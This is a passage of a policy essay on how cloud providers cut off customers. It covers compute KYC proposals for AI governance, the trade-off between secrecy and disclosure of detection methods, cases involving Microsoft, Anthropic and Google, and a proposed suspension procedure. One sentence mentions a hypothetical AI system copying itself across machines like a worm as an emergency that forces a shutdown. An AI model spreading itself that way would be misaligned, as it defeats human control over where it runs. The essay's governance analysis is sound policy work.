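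Explanations can do little to reduce some violations. A customer who hasn't paid usually knows the rule but lacks the money. A wrongly flagged customer has no rule to learn, but might still avoid another suspension if the provider explained what looked suspicious. Given such an explanation, SSLMate could have changed its design once, with some confidence that the change would work.

A cloud provider could test this directly. Among customers with badly secured servers, it could send a random half its usual notice and the rest a notice giving the specific rule, the server's name and the time of the problem. It could then compare how quickly each group got back online, how many won an appeal and how many had the same problem again. Staff would also need to inspect a random sample of accounts that the detector no longer flagged, because the provider would otherwise count abusers who had learned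 to avoid detection as reformed customers.

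## Does secrecy help or harm cutoffs as a safety check on AI?

Some researchers want cloud providers to cut off customers who use rented chips for dangerous AI work. Unlike a cutoff over an unpaid bill, this gives the provider a reason for secrecy, because a customer who learns how the provider detected the work may hide it better next time. Keeping detection methods secret probably makes the safety check more effective. But if the provider also hides the rule and the general grounds for the cutoff, the check usually gets worse, because mistakes go uncorrected and nobody outside can tell why the provider acted.

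### Cloud providers as enforcers of AI rules

Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent from cloud providers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that governments could use this dependence to enforce rules on AI. Providers would act as securers, protecting models and data from theft; as record keepers, logging who used how much computing; as verifiers, checking who their customers were and whether their activities matched what they had reported; and as enforcers, restricting or withdrawing computing from customers who broke the rules.

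Instead of closing an account, a provider could enforce the proposal by stopping a single job, slowing the customer's access or withholding computing power until the developer showed that it had the necessary approval. The proposal covered only the few companies able to build the most advanced models, so a provider could examine cases individually.

Heim and colleagues found that providers could easily revoke an account but could not block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. They rejected routine access to either because it would violate customers' privacy. Providers would therefore rely mainly on billing records and technical measurements, which can show that a customer is probably training a large model but not whether the model is for designing medicines or weapons.

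A provider working from such limited evidence will sometimes be wrong. The proposal partly allows for this by letting a provider ask a customer to justify unusual activity, much as a bank asks about a suspicious payment. A developer might then show that it had trained several small models, not one large one. This would work like a hearing before a cutoff, although Heim and colleagues present it as a way to check compliance rather than as a customer's right. They also call for "a process for appeal and corrective action" but don't describe how it would work.

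*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a US scheme modelled on banking. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks verify who a customer is and, in some proposals, what the customer is doing. Providers would check the owners and purposes of any company using about as much computing as the leading models of 2023 had needed. They would report high-risk customers to the government, which could order providers to pause or end service to anyone who violated the scheme.

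The suggested warning signs included unclear funding, links to a country of concern and a request for far more computing power than leading models typically used. An honest start-up with a secretive investor and an ambitious plan could show two of these signs. Egan and Heim suggested that a company might have to explain its funding or lose access, which would at least give it a chance to respond. They proposed penalties for providers that failed to carry out the checks, but no appeal for customers cut off by mistake.

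One-sided penalties would encourage providers to suspend customers whenever they were in doubt. Penalties can strongly affect behaviour, as the same proposal's history of banking shows. US banks largely ignored a reporting rule for more than a decade, until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985 and reporting rose sharply.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a worldwide "pause button" for AI training above a set amount of computing. It would combine KYC checks with export controls and with hardware that could shut down large groups of chips automatically. An automatic shutdown leaves no time to hear from the customer first, so any correction would have to come afterward.

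### What became of the KYC proposals

The US Department of Commerce took up part of the idea in January 2024. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) explains that the department, acting under executive orders from 2021 and 2023, proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted, and the department does not appear to have finalised it since.

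A second attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have restricted Chinese companies' use of American cloud services for AI development. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the National Law Review observed that this seemed to reopen the gap.

Since then, the US government has added customer checks through export controls on chips. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows some chip exports to China if, among other conditions, the buyer uses "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

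A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

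This is a licensing rule, not a general KYC scheme, but a data centre can hardly comply without finding out who owns its large customers. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to keep serving them. Some customers will probably lose service as a result.

These cutoffs should be among the easiest to explain. The rule is public, and if the provider is wrong about who owns a customer, the customer can prove it with company records. The provider could also use the 90 days to warn customers, since a warning would reveal nothing about its detection methods.

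### The case for secrecy

A detection method becomes less useful when the people it targets learn how it works, because they can avoid the signal that gave them away and tell others to do the same. Egan and Heim point to banks, which had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day. Some customers began splitting larger sums to stay below the limit, which is now a crime in the US. As AI models become more valuable, Heim and colleagues expect customers to have stronger reasons to disguise AI work.

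A provider that reveals its method to one abuser may also need months to develop a replacement, and other abusers benefit in the meantime.

Advance warning creates a different problem, because a customer who learns on Monday that its account will close on Friday can copy its model elsewhere and delete its records. This is a good reason to withhold warning in serious cases, but a weaker reason to stay silent after a suspension, when the customer can no longer delete files on disks the provider controls. The customer could then destroy only evidence the provider doesn't hold, such as messages on the phones of the customer's employees.

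Emergencies can also leave no time for an explanation. Heim and colleagues give the example of an AI system that copies itself from machine to machine like a computer worm. A provider has to stop such a system before explaining why, but once the machines are off, the emergency is no longer a reason to withhold the explanation.

Finally, some evidence may come from police or from an employee who reported the customer's work. A detailed explanation could expose the employee or ruin the investigation. Tipping-off rules for banks are also meant to protect investigations.

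### The case against secrecy

Suppose a provider with its own AI model suspends a start-up that is building a competing one, and says only that it acted for safety. Outsiders could not tell from this alone whether the start-up was doing something dangerous, the provider's software made a mistake, the provider wanted to slow a competitor, or a government official asked for the cutoff.

Commercial rivalry is a realistic concern because many providers have a stake in AI development. Heim and colleagues noted that Google built data centres for its own AI products, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to Microsoft and Amazon. They worried that a provider might help a partner evade the rules. Secret cutoffs would create the opposite danger, because a provider might use the rules against its partner's competitors.

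Outsiders can judge a government's role only if somebody discloses it. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had disabled its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers. It had received a US government directive to suspend foreign nationals' access, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate. Because of the announcement, customers knew they hadn't broken a rule, and critics knew to direct their complaints at the government.

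Secrecy also prevents providers from learning about their mistakes. Suppose a company trains 40 small weather models at once, and its provider mistakes them for one very large model. The company could clear this up in an afternoon if it knew what the provider suspected. Otherwise, it may send invoices and identity documents, and the provider may conclude that its detector was right. The detector will then probably flag the next weather company too.

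A safety rule should also influence customers who never get cut off. A laboratory that knows which experiments need approval can ask for it in advance. If the rule is secret or too vague to apply, the laboratory can only guess which experiments need approval.

Honest customers may also move to providers that watch them less closely. Both proposals warn that strict oversight in one country could push customers toward providers in others. Neither measured how many would leave, so the size of the effect is unknown. But unexplained cutoffs would give customers another reason to leave, especially drug companies, since software might mistake their legitimate research for something dangerous. The more careful provider would then no longer see the kind of work it was supposed to monitor.

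### What a provider can safely disclose

These arguments seem to conflict less when a provider considers each piece of information separately. In an AI case, it could disclose up to five things:

| Information | Example | Does disclosing it help abusers avoid detection? |
|---|---|---|
| The fact of the cutoff | "We have suspended this project" | Hardly ever; the customer can see that it is offline |
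| The rule | "Training above this size requires approval" | Rarely, if the rule is already public |
| The kind of evidence | "Your pattern of use" or "an outside complaint" | Usually a little; more if it points to a particular informant |
| The evidence itself | The job, the time and the records | Sometimes; the provider may need to remove parts |
| The detection method | The exact signals and the level that triggers an alert | Yes, often |

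A provider can almost always disclose that it has cut off a customer. The main exception is a secret investigation in which police want the account to keep running, but in that case the provider hasn't cut the customer off.

Rules with a numerical limit are harder to publish, because knowing the limit encourages customers to stay just below it. But customers can't comply with a limit they don't know. A provider can publish the limit and keep secret the lower level at which its staff start to look more closely.

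An innocent customer often most needs to know what kind of evidence led to the cutoff, because then they know what to explain. But if only two employees knew about a project, even the words "an outside complaint" might identify the person who reported it.

Customers can already see much of the evidence behind a cutoff, such as the name of a job and when it ran. If the provider repeats these details to an abuser, the abuser learns which job attracted attention, but not why. Disclosing the detection method carries the greatest risk and is usually least useful to an honest customer, who can explain the work without knowing how the software scored it.

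### Weighing wrongful outages against returning abusers

Giving suspended customers full reasons, including the detection method, can add more days of abuse than it saves in wrongful outage. Take a hypothetical provider that wrongly suspends 200 customers in a year. With full reasons, each gets back online four days sooner on average, which saves 800 days of outage. But 45 abusers also learn enough to return under new accounts, and each operates for 20 days before the provider catches them again, which adds 900 days of abuse.

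Giving full reasons is better than silence only if the 900 days of abuse do less harm than the 800 days of wrongful outage. This means a day of abuse must do less than about 0.89 (800 ÷ 900) times as much harm as a day of wrongful outage.

If the provider names the rule but not the method, innocent customers still save 800 days because they can work out what to explain. Only five abusers return, adding 100 days of abuse, so the threshold rises to 800 ÷ 100, or 8.

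| What the provider discloses | Days of wrongful outage saved | Days of abuse added | Better than silence if a day of abuse does less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule and the method | 800 | 900 | 0.89 times the harm of a day of outage |
| The rule only | 800 | 100 | 8 times the harm of a day of outage |

In this example, disclosing the method never helps, because it adds 800 days of abuse and saves no further days of outage. This assumes that innocent customers need only the rule. If naming the rule alone saved 600 days of outage, disclosing the method as well would save another 200 but add 800 days of abuse. That would be worthwhile only if a day of abuse did less than a quarter of the harm of a day of outage.

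Unauthorised cryptocurrency mining might meet even that test. A customer who mines on machines it pays for takes processors that others could have rented, but a day of this probably does much less harm than a day without servers does to an ordinary business. A provider should therefore readily tell the customer that it was cut off under the mining rule, and which machine and time were involved.

The balance can be very different for dangerous AI work. If a day of work on a biological weapon does, on average, as much harm as 1,000 days of wrongful outage, the 100 days of abuse in the example would equal 100,000 days of outage, compared with the 800 saved. If a day of abuse did more than 40 times the harm of a day of outage, even one returning abuser, active for 20 days, would outweigh the benefit.

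This doesn't justify silence toward every customer accused of dangerous AI work. The high figure applies only to customers who are doing something dangerous, and the provider may have flagged many who aren't. Wrongly flagged customers can also suffer large losses. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, had cost $50 million. And because few customers can afford work on that scale, the provider can have experts review each case before deciding what to disclose, which would be impractical for thousands of suspected miners.

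Providers may also describe ordinary disputes as safety cases to avoid explaining them. If an accusation of dangerous AI work justifies more secrecy, someone outside the team that made the accusation needs to check whether it is plausible.

The example leaves out some harms. It counts all outages equally, although an outage at a hospital is worse than one in a test project, and it assumes that returning abusers would otherwise have stopped. A provider that randomly varied its notices could replace the invented numbers with its own data.

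### Microsoft's cutoff of an Israeli intelligence unit

In September 2025, Microsoft publicly explained a cutoff without revealing much that would help anyone avoid detection. The case began on 6 August, when the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had used Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

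Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. After the new report, it opened another review with an outside law firm. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft had stopped providing some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

Smith cited Microsoft's rule against providing technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. He said the reviewers had examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages between employees. These records supported parts of the investigation, including its claims that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions, and Smith said the decision did not affect its cybersecurity work for Israel.

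Microsoft did not publish the records or name the unit, which news reports identified as Unit 8200. It said its privacy commitments to customers had kept it from looking at the content the ministry stored. Smith credited the Guardian with providing information Microsoft could not have obtained itself. Microsoft could see that a customer was using a lot of storage, but it needed outsiders to suggest what the storage was for.

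Because Microsoft explained its decision, supporters and critics could debate whether the rule was right, whether Microsoft applied it to other governments, and whether the company had acted only because of protests and press coverage. If it had announced only "a violation of our terms", they could not have assessed its reasons.

The case also supports one argument for secrecy. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, several weeks before Microsoft disabled the services. The article effectively gave the unit a long warning. But the later explanation could not have caused the move, which again suggests that giving advance warning and explaining a cutoff afterward carry different risks.

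A military intelligence unit is an unusual customer, and Microsoft had strong reasons to explain itself once the story was public. It might have said far less about a small company with no press coverage. Even so, Microsoft showed that a provider can disclose the rule, the kind of evidence and some of the facts while keeping the underlying records private.

### The Claude accounts cut off in China

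A year later, on 24 September 2026, the Chinese technology news site Leiphone (雷峰网) published *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*, which described cutoffs in which two kinds of company controlled access. The headline translates roughly as "AWS and Microsoft in China face a wave of Claude account bans". This could mean that the two cloud companies had lost their own accounts or that they had closed other people's.

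According to the report, Anthropic had begun a new compliance check the previous week, and the people who lost access were customers of AWS and Microsoft in Greater China. The report relied on unnamed sources and included no comment from any of the three companies. It does not make clear whether Anthropic blocked the accounts itself or had the cloud companies do it.

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites legal and security risks, including laws that could force companies to share data with intelligence services. Anthropic extended the ban to companies with majority owners in countries such as China, even when they operate abroad, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese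 Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reported that some Chinese companies still reached Claude through overseas subsidiaries and cloud services.

Many of the customers in the September report may therefore have broken a published rule. 雷峰网's sources said sales staff at foreign cloud companies in China had helped customers get around the regional limits. Some customers were now refusing to pay their bills, and the two cloud companies could lose several hundred million dollars in revenue.

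The unpaid bills suggest that at least some customers had bought Claude through AWS or Microsoft. Such a customer has a contract with the cloud provider, but the decision to cut it off came from Anthropic, which it may never have dealt with. If it complains, the cloud provider's staff may not know what Anthropic found, and Anthropic's staff may not have the customer's contract or know who its contact is.

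The company that makes the decision should supply the reasons, because only it knows which rule and evidence it used. If the cloud provider is the one that deals with the customer, it should pass the reasons on and say who made the decision and where to appeal. If the developer only reports a concern and the cloud provider decides to act, the cloud provider should give the reasons itself. A customer shouldn't have to work out which company is responsible for what before it can ask for a review.

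The cloud provider may also be a poor choice to hear the appeal. It earns money from the customer, and if its sales staff did help people evade the rule, it has a reason to avoid a close look at what happened. But Anthropic would be reviewing its own decision. Neither is fully independent, so it would help if each had to keep a record that an outsider could inspect.

Anthropic could explain this rule without revealing how it identifies users. A notice could say that the account appeared to belong to a company controlled from an unsupported region, and ask for ownership records if that was wrong. A Kenyan company with Kenyan owners could then answer the accusation. A company that was evading the rule would learn only that Anthropic had caught it, which it could already tell from being cut off.

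Other users' experiences suggest such notices are needed. Osawa's *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* describes a Beijing start-up's co-founder who suddenly lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after Anthropic introduced new identity checks. He apparently did not know whether the checks were the reason.

An Anthropic policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 makes access to Claude depend on users' location and who owns their company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Some users said their accounts were closed after they verified their identity with a Chinese passport, while others kept access. Both outcomes could be consistent with the policy, since a Chinese citizen may live in a supported country. But a user who loses access can't tell whether Anthropic objected to their location or their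 employer, or mistook their nationality for their place of residence.

### Between silence and full disclosure

A provider that can't safely explain a cutoff immediately may be able to explain it later. Delayed notice suits cases where explaining is only temporarily dangerous, such as when police need three days to secure evidence. It does little to protect a detection method, which will still need to be secret after three days. The delay also needs a fixed end, or it can turn into permanent secrecy.

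Routinely delaying reasons could undo much of the time saved. In the invented example, withholding reasons from all 200 innocent customers for three extra days could cancel out up to 600 of the 800 days saved, compared with at most 30 days if only ten customers had to wait. A provider should therefore have to justify each delay, and should still tell the customer immediately that the suspension has happened and when to expect more information.

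Providers could confidentially report every safety cutoff, with its evidence, to a regulator that would look for patterns. The regulator might notice, for example, that a provider with its own AI model mostly suspended competitors. It could also compare providers to see whether one was making unusually many mistakes. Heim and colleagues already suggested that providers report suspected violations to the government, so reporting cutoffs too would be a modest addition.

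But a confidential report doesn't help the suspended customer unless the regulator also hears complaints. Otherwise the regulator would see only the provider's account, even though the customer may know a fact that shows the evidence is wrong. Reporting to the government is also a weak safeguard if the government pressed for the cutoff. Heim and colleagues warned that governments would have strong incentives to misuse the information they got from cloud providers. At a minimum, a regulator would need to be legally independent of the officials who can request cutoffs, and to publish totals.

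Another possibility is to let an independent reviewer see what the customer can't. British courts do something similar in some national security cases, where a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents a person in hearings they may not attend. The advocate can challenge secret evidence, but after seeing it generally can't discuss the case with the person without permission. An advocate who doesn't know the person's side may therefore miss an obvious reply.

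In 2009 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, had to know enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. By that standard, a cloud customer would normally be told which rule it allegedly broke, what kind of evidence there was and roughly when the activity took place, while the reviewer could see the rest.

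This would work best for a small number of serious AI cases. The reviewer would need technical knowledge, access to the provider's records and the power to have the customer's service restored. That expense would make little sense for a $20 mining dispute, but it would be small compared with a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

Customers have secrets too, and an AI company may not want to hand over its code to prove that its work is harmless. Heim and colleagues describe confidential computing as a possible solution. Special hardware could confirm one fact about a job, such as which data it used, without revealing anything else. In 2024, developers had not yet fully tested these methods for this purpose. Until the methods are reliable, the reviewer could inspect the code under a duty of confidentiality and tell the provider only whether the code broke the rule.

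## What would a workable cutoff procedure look like?

A workable procedure lets a provider stop an attack within minutes and gets a wrongly suspended customer back online within hours. The provider would warn the customer first when delay is safe, and otherwise restrict only the part of the account that is causing harm. It would name the rule it applied, let the customer access their data, have a person review the case quickly and restart whatever it turned off. Providers already take many of these steps, but rarely all of them for the same customer. Google's response to a mistaken ban in November 2026 includes some of them but does not change how most cloud suspensions are handled.

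### Google's wrongful ban of 28 November 2026

On 28 November, Noah Dunnagan, an engineer at Railway, posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account, and millions of people saw it. According to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026), Google claimed that a bot had created the account or used it alongside several others. Google had mistakenly suspended Railway itself in May.

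Dunnagan suspected that the cause was Antigravity, Google's app for programming with AI agents, because he lost the account while completing an identity check for it. Other developers began to worry that they could lose their email and photos for breaking an AI tool's rules. Google restored the account within a day. Sharma reported that Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed systems that look for hijacked accounts. InternetUA's *Google розширює відновлення акаунтів через SMS* (2026) reports that Dunnagan later confirmed he had left the account unused for a long time and then activated a gift trial. A thief who takes over an old account might behave the same way.

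From 1 December, Google let many more people unlock a suspended account with a code sent by text message, without waiting for staff to review an appeal. The code won't work in every case, and users should have a verified phone number on the account.

Google also rewrote Antigravity's terms. Sharma (2026) explained in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* that users risked losing their "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts" under the old terms, and that some feared the loss could extend further. Under the new terms, users who commit a violation lose access only to Antigravity and can appeal.

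The text codes address the mistake Google made, because a person wrongly taken for a bot can now often correct the error without needing a post to go viral. The new terms address a different problem and would not have protected Dunnagan, who didn't lose his account for misusing Antigravity.

Neither change helps much when a company's cloud project is suspended. A code can show who controls a phone, but not whether a server was mining cryptocurrency. The Antigravity terms also don't cover customers who build their own software on Google's models. *Google Cloud account globally restricted after legitimate Gemini API use* (2026) is a post by a customer who was using Gemini to describe videos for blind people. On 2 September, a paid project and a free one stopped working, and about 20 minutes later Google told the customer that it had restricted their access to all of Google Cloud. Google says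 it normally warns people who misuse Gemini and disables only that service, but it may treat Google Cloud as a single service.

The right to appeal is also weaker without a deadline for the provider's reply. One user filed the official Antigravity appeal form and received no response, according to the post *Appeal Request*. In February, Google had promised clear steps for restoring access, after restricting people who used Antigravity through other companies' tools and then letting them all back in, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. Google may still go further, since its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it was "looking at the whole area", according to IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026).

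### What suspended customers ask for

Cloud customers have asked for more than easier login. In Jack_Ikard's *What if Gmail went down for 7+ days*, an online retailer described losing the system that ran its internal operations after someone hijacked its project to use Google's AI models. The retailer said it had deleted its access keys and completed Google's security checks, but the project stayed locked.

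The retailer wanted a deadline for the security review, a named person responsible for the case, and restricted access to repair the project. It also wanted Google to review the bill automatically after confirming a hijacking and to make it harder for strangers to run up charges with a key that appears in public code.

Suspended customers need enough access to fix the problem, because a full suspension can prevent them from making the repairs the provider wants. Tanveer116004 (2026) could not read the activity logs or replace the keys after Google suspended a project for suspected hijacking. In *Project suspended for alleged crypto mining*, the owner of a live-events app denied mining but could not see the logs that might have shown what happened.

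AWS already lets customers ask for access to a blocked server if they promise to fix it immediately, so requiring providers to offer repair access is realistic. But an intruder may still have the administrator's password. The provider should therefore check the owner's identity again before opening repair access, and that access should not allow anyone to start machines or send traffic to other networks.

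The billing demand is reasonable too. In *Appeal* (2026), an independent developer who usually spent $5 a day or less admitted accidentally publishing a key, which someone used to spend about $1,924 overnight. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that other victims have lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Such losses are also a reason for the provider to block a stolen key immediately rather than wait for the owner.

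### Eight steps, from warning to published counts

The table combines these demands with existing practice. The last column shows whether someone has already adopted or proposed each item, or whether it is only an inference from the cases.

| Step | What the provider does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Warn | Gives time to respond when delay is safe | Adopted by Google for most policy violations and by Microsoft for unpaid bills |
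| 2. Restrict narrowly | Stops the key, server or job that causes the harm | Promised by Microsoft; AWS does it for leaked keys |
| 3. Notify | Uses two channels, at least one outside its own services | Proposed in the Santa Clara consultation; the outside channel is an inference |
| 4. Explain | Names the rule, the resource, the time and the facts | Required by EU law for many suspensions |
| 5. Protect data | Lets the customer copy lawful data during a dispute | Microsoft keeps storage readable on disabled subscriptions; a general right is an inference |
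| 6. Review | Has a person with power to reverse the decision examine it | In the Santa Clara Principles; a deadline in hours is an inference |
| 7. Restore | Restarts services and checks that they work | Inference from Railway's outage |
| 8. Publish | Counts suspensions, appeals, reversals and outage time | Mostly in the Santa Clara Principles; outage time is an inference |

Whether a provider can safely delay a cutoff depends mainly on who is harmed while the account keeps running. The provider can usually wait if the customer hasn't paid a bill, but not if the account is being used to attack someone else.

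Many cases fall between these two. When Google cut off Antigravity users in February, the product's lead, Varun Mohan, said it had to "quickly shut off access" because their use was slowing the service for everyone. He also acknowledged that some of them didn't know about the rule, VentureBeat reported. Google could perhaps have limited each person's use while they read a warning.

Google already lets companies that resell its cloud services impose a similarly narrow restriction. They can suspend a customer's billing subaccount, which prevents the customer from creating new virtual machines but leaves existing ones available, according to Google Cloud. The same restriction would suit an established customer with an overdue bill or an unexplained jump in orders.

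A customer also needs a way to answer the notice without logging in, and the provider needs to verify who is answering. Google Cloud has checks for a related problem, when someone loses access to a project whose registered owners don't respond. It may ask for the latest billed amount, the names of particular resources, or a change to the company's domain records, but it doesn't accept an account manager's word. A suspended customer could pass the same checks from any computer if it had saved the details and kept its domain with another company.

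Suspended customers should be able to retrieve their data without winning an appeal. Google Cloud tells them to appeal if they want to download it. In the forum thread *My GCP VPS was suspended*, aman9999 denied mining and asked for temporary access to save some configuration files. Someone replied by pointing to the appeal process. A provider could instead copy the files, except malware and illegal material, to a separate read-only store and let the verified owner download them.

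Before cutting off a customer, the provider should save a list of what is running, so that it can later restore disks, networks and machines in the right order. Khanduri and De Arkland described how Railway got its account back within minutes, but its services did not return with it. Google warns customers that even after a billing suspension, they may need to restart some services by hand. The provider should close the case only when the customer confirms that the service works or, if the customer doesn't reply, after running its own tests.

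### A hijacked account at two in the morning

Suppose an intruder steals an access key from the four-person firm that runs a booking system for veterinary clinics. The firm normally uses eight servers. The intruder starts 60 more and mines cryptocurrency on them.

| Time | What the provider does | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Its software detects mining on the 60 new servers | Nothing yet; the staff are asleep |
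| 02:02 | Blocks the stolen key, stops the 60 servers and prevents new ones from starting | Keep taking bookings on its eight older servers |
| 02:05 | Texts and emails two contacts with the rule, the key, the servers and the time | Reply from a phone |
| 03:00 | Verifies the administrator and opens repair access | Read the logs and replace the keys |
| 05:00 | Has a reviewer check the repairs, then lifts the remaining limits | Start new servers |
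| 06:00 | Asks the firm to confirm that everything works | Test a booking |
| Within a week | Reviews the mining charges and adds the case to its published counts | Dispute the bill |

The provider has no reason to delay notice here. The thief can already see that the servers have stopped, and the firm needs to find the leak. The provider withholds only the exact signals its software uses. If nobody at the firm wakes up until eight, the clinics can still take bookings.

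The case is harder if the mining program is on one of the eight original servers. The provider should then disconnect that server and phone the firm, because some bookings may fail. It should not delete the server, which may hold the firm's data and evidence of how the intruder got in.

If the provider has misread ordinary activity as mining, the administrator can explain it at 03:00 and the reviewer can reverse the decision.

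### A customer suspected of dangerous AI work

Suppose a biotechnology start-up rents 2,000 AI chips. The provider's published rules require approval before anyone trains a large model on data about dangerous pathogens. A former employee reports that the start-up is training such a model without approval, and the provider finds a job of about the size that training would require.

| Hour | What the provider does | What the start-up knows |
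|---|---|---|
| 0 | Receives the report and finds the job | Nothing |
| 1 | Asks a biologist and an AI specialist to assess the report; police ask for time to secure evidence | Nothing |
| 2 | Saves the job's progress, pauses it and blocks copying of the model | The job has stopped, and reasons will follow by hour 72 |
| 24 | Gives an outside reviewer the evidence and its grounds for the delay | The reviewer's role and how to send a message |
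| 72 | Sends its reasons, unless the reviewer has approved one further delay | The rule, the job, the time and how to appeal |
| 96 | Lets the reviewer inspect the start-up's code and reply in confidence | Which points the reviewer still needs to settle |
| 120 | Resumes the job or ends the contract | The decision and the reasons for it |

The provider gives no advance warning, because the start-up could copy the model and continue elsewhere. It tells the start-up immediately after pausing the job. A manager outside the investigating team must approve delaying the explanation at hour 2 and record the reasons. The outside reviewer can end the delay at hour 24, so neither the investigators nor the police can extend it alone. A court's secrecy order would override this timetable, but the provider should still ask the court to set an end date.

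Without the police request, the provider could name the rule at hour 2. It might still have to leave out the former employee's report to protect that person.

If each chip costs $3 an hour, the start-up loses $420,000 of computing between hour 2 and hour 72, and $708,000 by hour 120. Under terms like AWS's, it would still owe fees for that time. If the start-up was innocent, the provider should cancel the charges and resume the job from its saved point. This requirement would also give the provider a reason to finish the review quickly.

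### Who could review the provider's decision

The provider's own staff should usually hear the first appeal, because they can access the records and restart the machines within hours. Public Knowledge suggested using reviewers from outside the original decision-maker's chain of command, but they would still work for the company that imposed the suspension.

Some other industries have independent review, and cloud services could adapt it. The options below all extend those arrangements, so the suggestions for funding them and making them binding are partly inference.

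| Reviewer | Who would pay | What would make the decision binding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU dispute bodies, extended to cloud providers | The provider, as platforms do now | A change in EU law | Decisions have often taken about two months |
| An ombudsman like the one for British banks | Providers, through a levy and a fee for each case | Legislation, once the customer accepts the decision | Too slow for an urgent outage |
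| A panel named in the cloud contract | The provider, plus a small fee that it refunds if the customer wins | The contract itself | The provider may choose friendly reviewers |
| A specialist reviewer for serious AI cases | A levy on large compute providers | Legislation or a condition of a licence | Few people have the right expertise |

A panel set up by contract would be the quickest option because it needs no new law. To reduce favouritism, a customer association could help choose the panellists, and the provider could pay them a fixed fee whichever side wins. The contract should let the panel order access to data within a day, even if the full dispute takes longer to decide.

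A provider could still refuse to offer such a panel, or drop it from the next version of its terms. Small customers have little power to object, so an ombudsman backed by legislation would probably protect them more reliably. Either the panel or the ombudsman would be too slow for the AI start-up unless someone was already on call by hour 24.

### Cost to small providers

A small hosting company can't copy Google's staffing. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times, or 168 hours a week, takes at least four full-time employees, and probably five to allow for holidays and illness. At $80,000 each, five would cost $400,000 a year, or 8% of revenue for a company with sales of $5 million.

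Most of the procedure costs much less. A small provider can send a text message, fill in the rule and server name automatically, and keep a suspended customer's disks for 30 days. It could share night-time reviewers with other small hosts or promise a review on the next working day. Waiting until the next working day is acceptable only if the provider's engineers can restrict one server without closing the account. Otherwise, an innocent customer could be offline for a whole weekend.

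The Digital Services Act exempts small hosts from annual reports but still requires them to give reasons. A law on cloud suspensions could follow this precedent by relaxing the deadlines for small firms while keeping the duty to notify.

### Floods of appeals from fraudsters

Many suspended accounts belong to fraudsters, who can also appeal. When Google reformed its procedures in 2018, its vice president Benjamin Treynor Sloss said the company still needed to remove "the inevitable bad actors and fraud", according to Tech Monitor. Fraudsters can now use AI to write thousands of plausible appeals.

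Reviewers should rely on facts they can check, such as payment history, control of a domain and what a server was doing at the time. Software could sort appeals by that evidence and by the harm an outage would cause. It could also reject repeated appeals that add nothing new, provided the customer has already received the reasons. Staff would then spend little time on appeals from a day-old account that used a stolen card.

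Requiring this evidence would disadvantage some honest new customers, who have neither a payment history nor a company domain. The provider could let them verify their identity another way and return with a low spending limit. The provider would risk a small loss if it misjudged a customer, but new customers could build a record.

### Better treatment for large customers

Google already treats some customers more carefully than others. Google Cloud announced several protections in *Improving our account management policies to better support customers* (2018). According to 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support*, Google promised to stop automatically suspending established customers who paid offline when it suspected fraud. Established customers who paid online would get a delay, and everyone else would get a second human review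 before suspension. A reply in *Project repeatedly suspended*, apparently from a Google employee, similarly describes an "even higher bar" for customers who spend more.

There are good reasons for some of this. A long payment history is evidence that a customer is honest, and suspending a company like Railway harms far more people than suspending a test project. But a bakery that has paid $20 a month for six years has a long payment history too. Providers should judge reliability by how long a customer has paid and followed the rules, and urgency by who depends on the service, regardless of the size of the bill.

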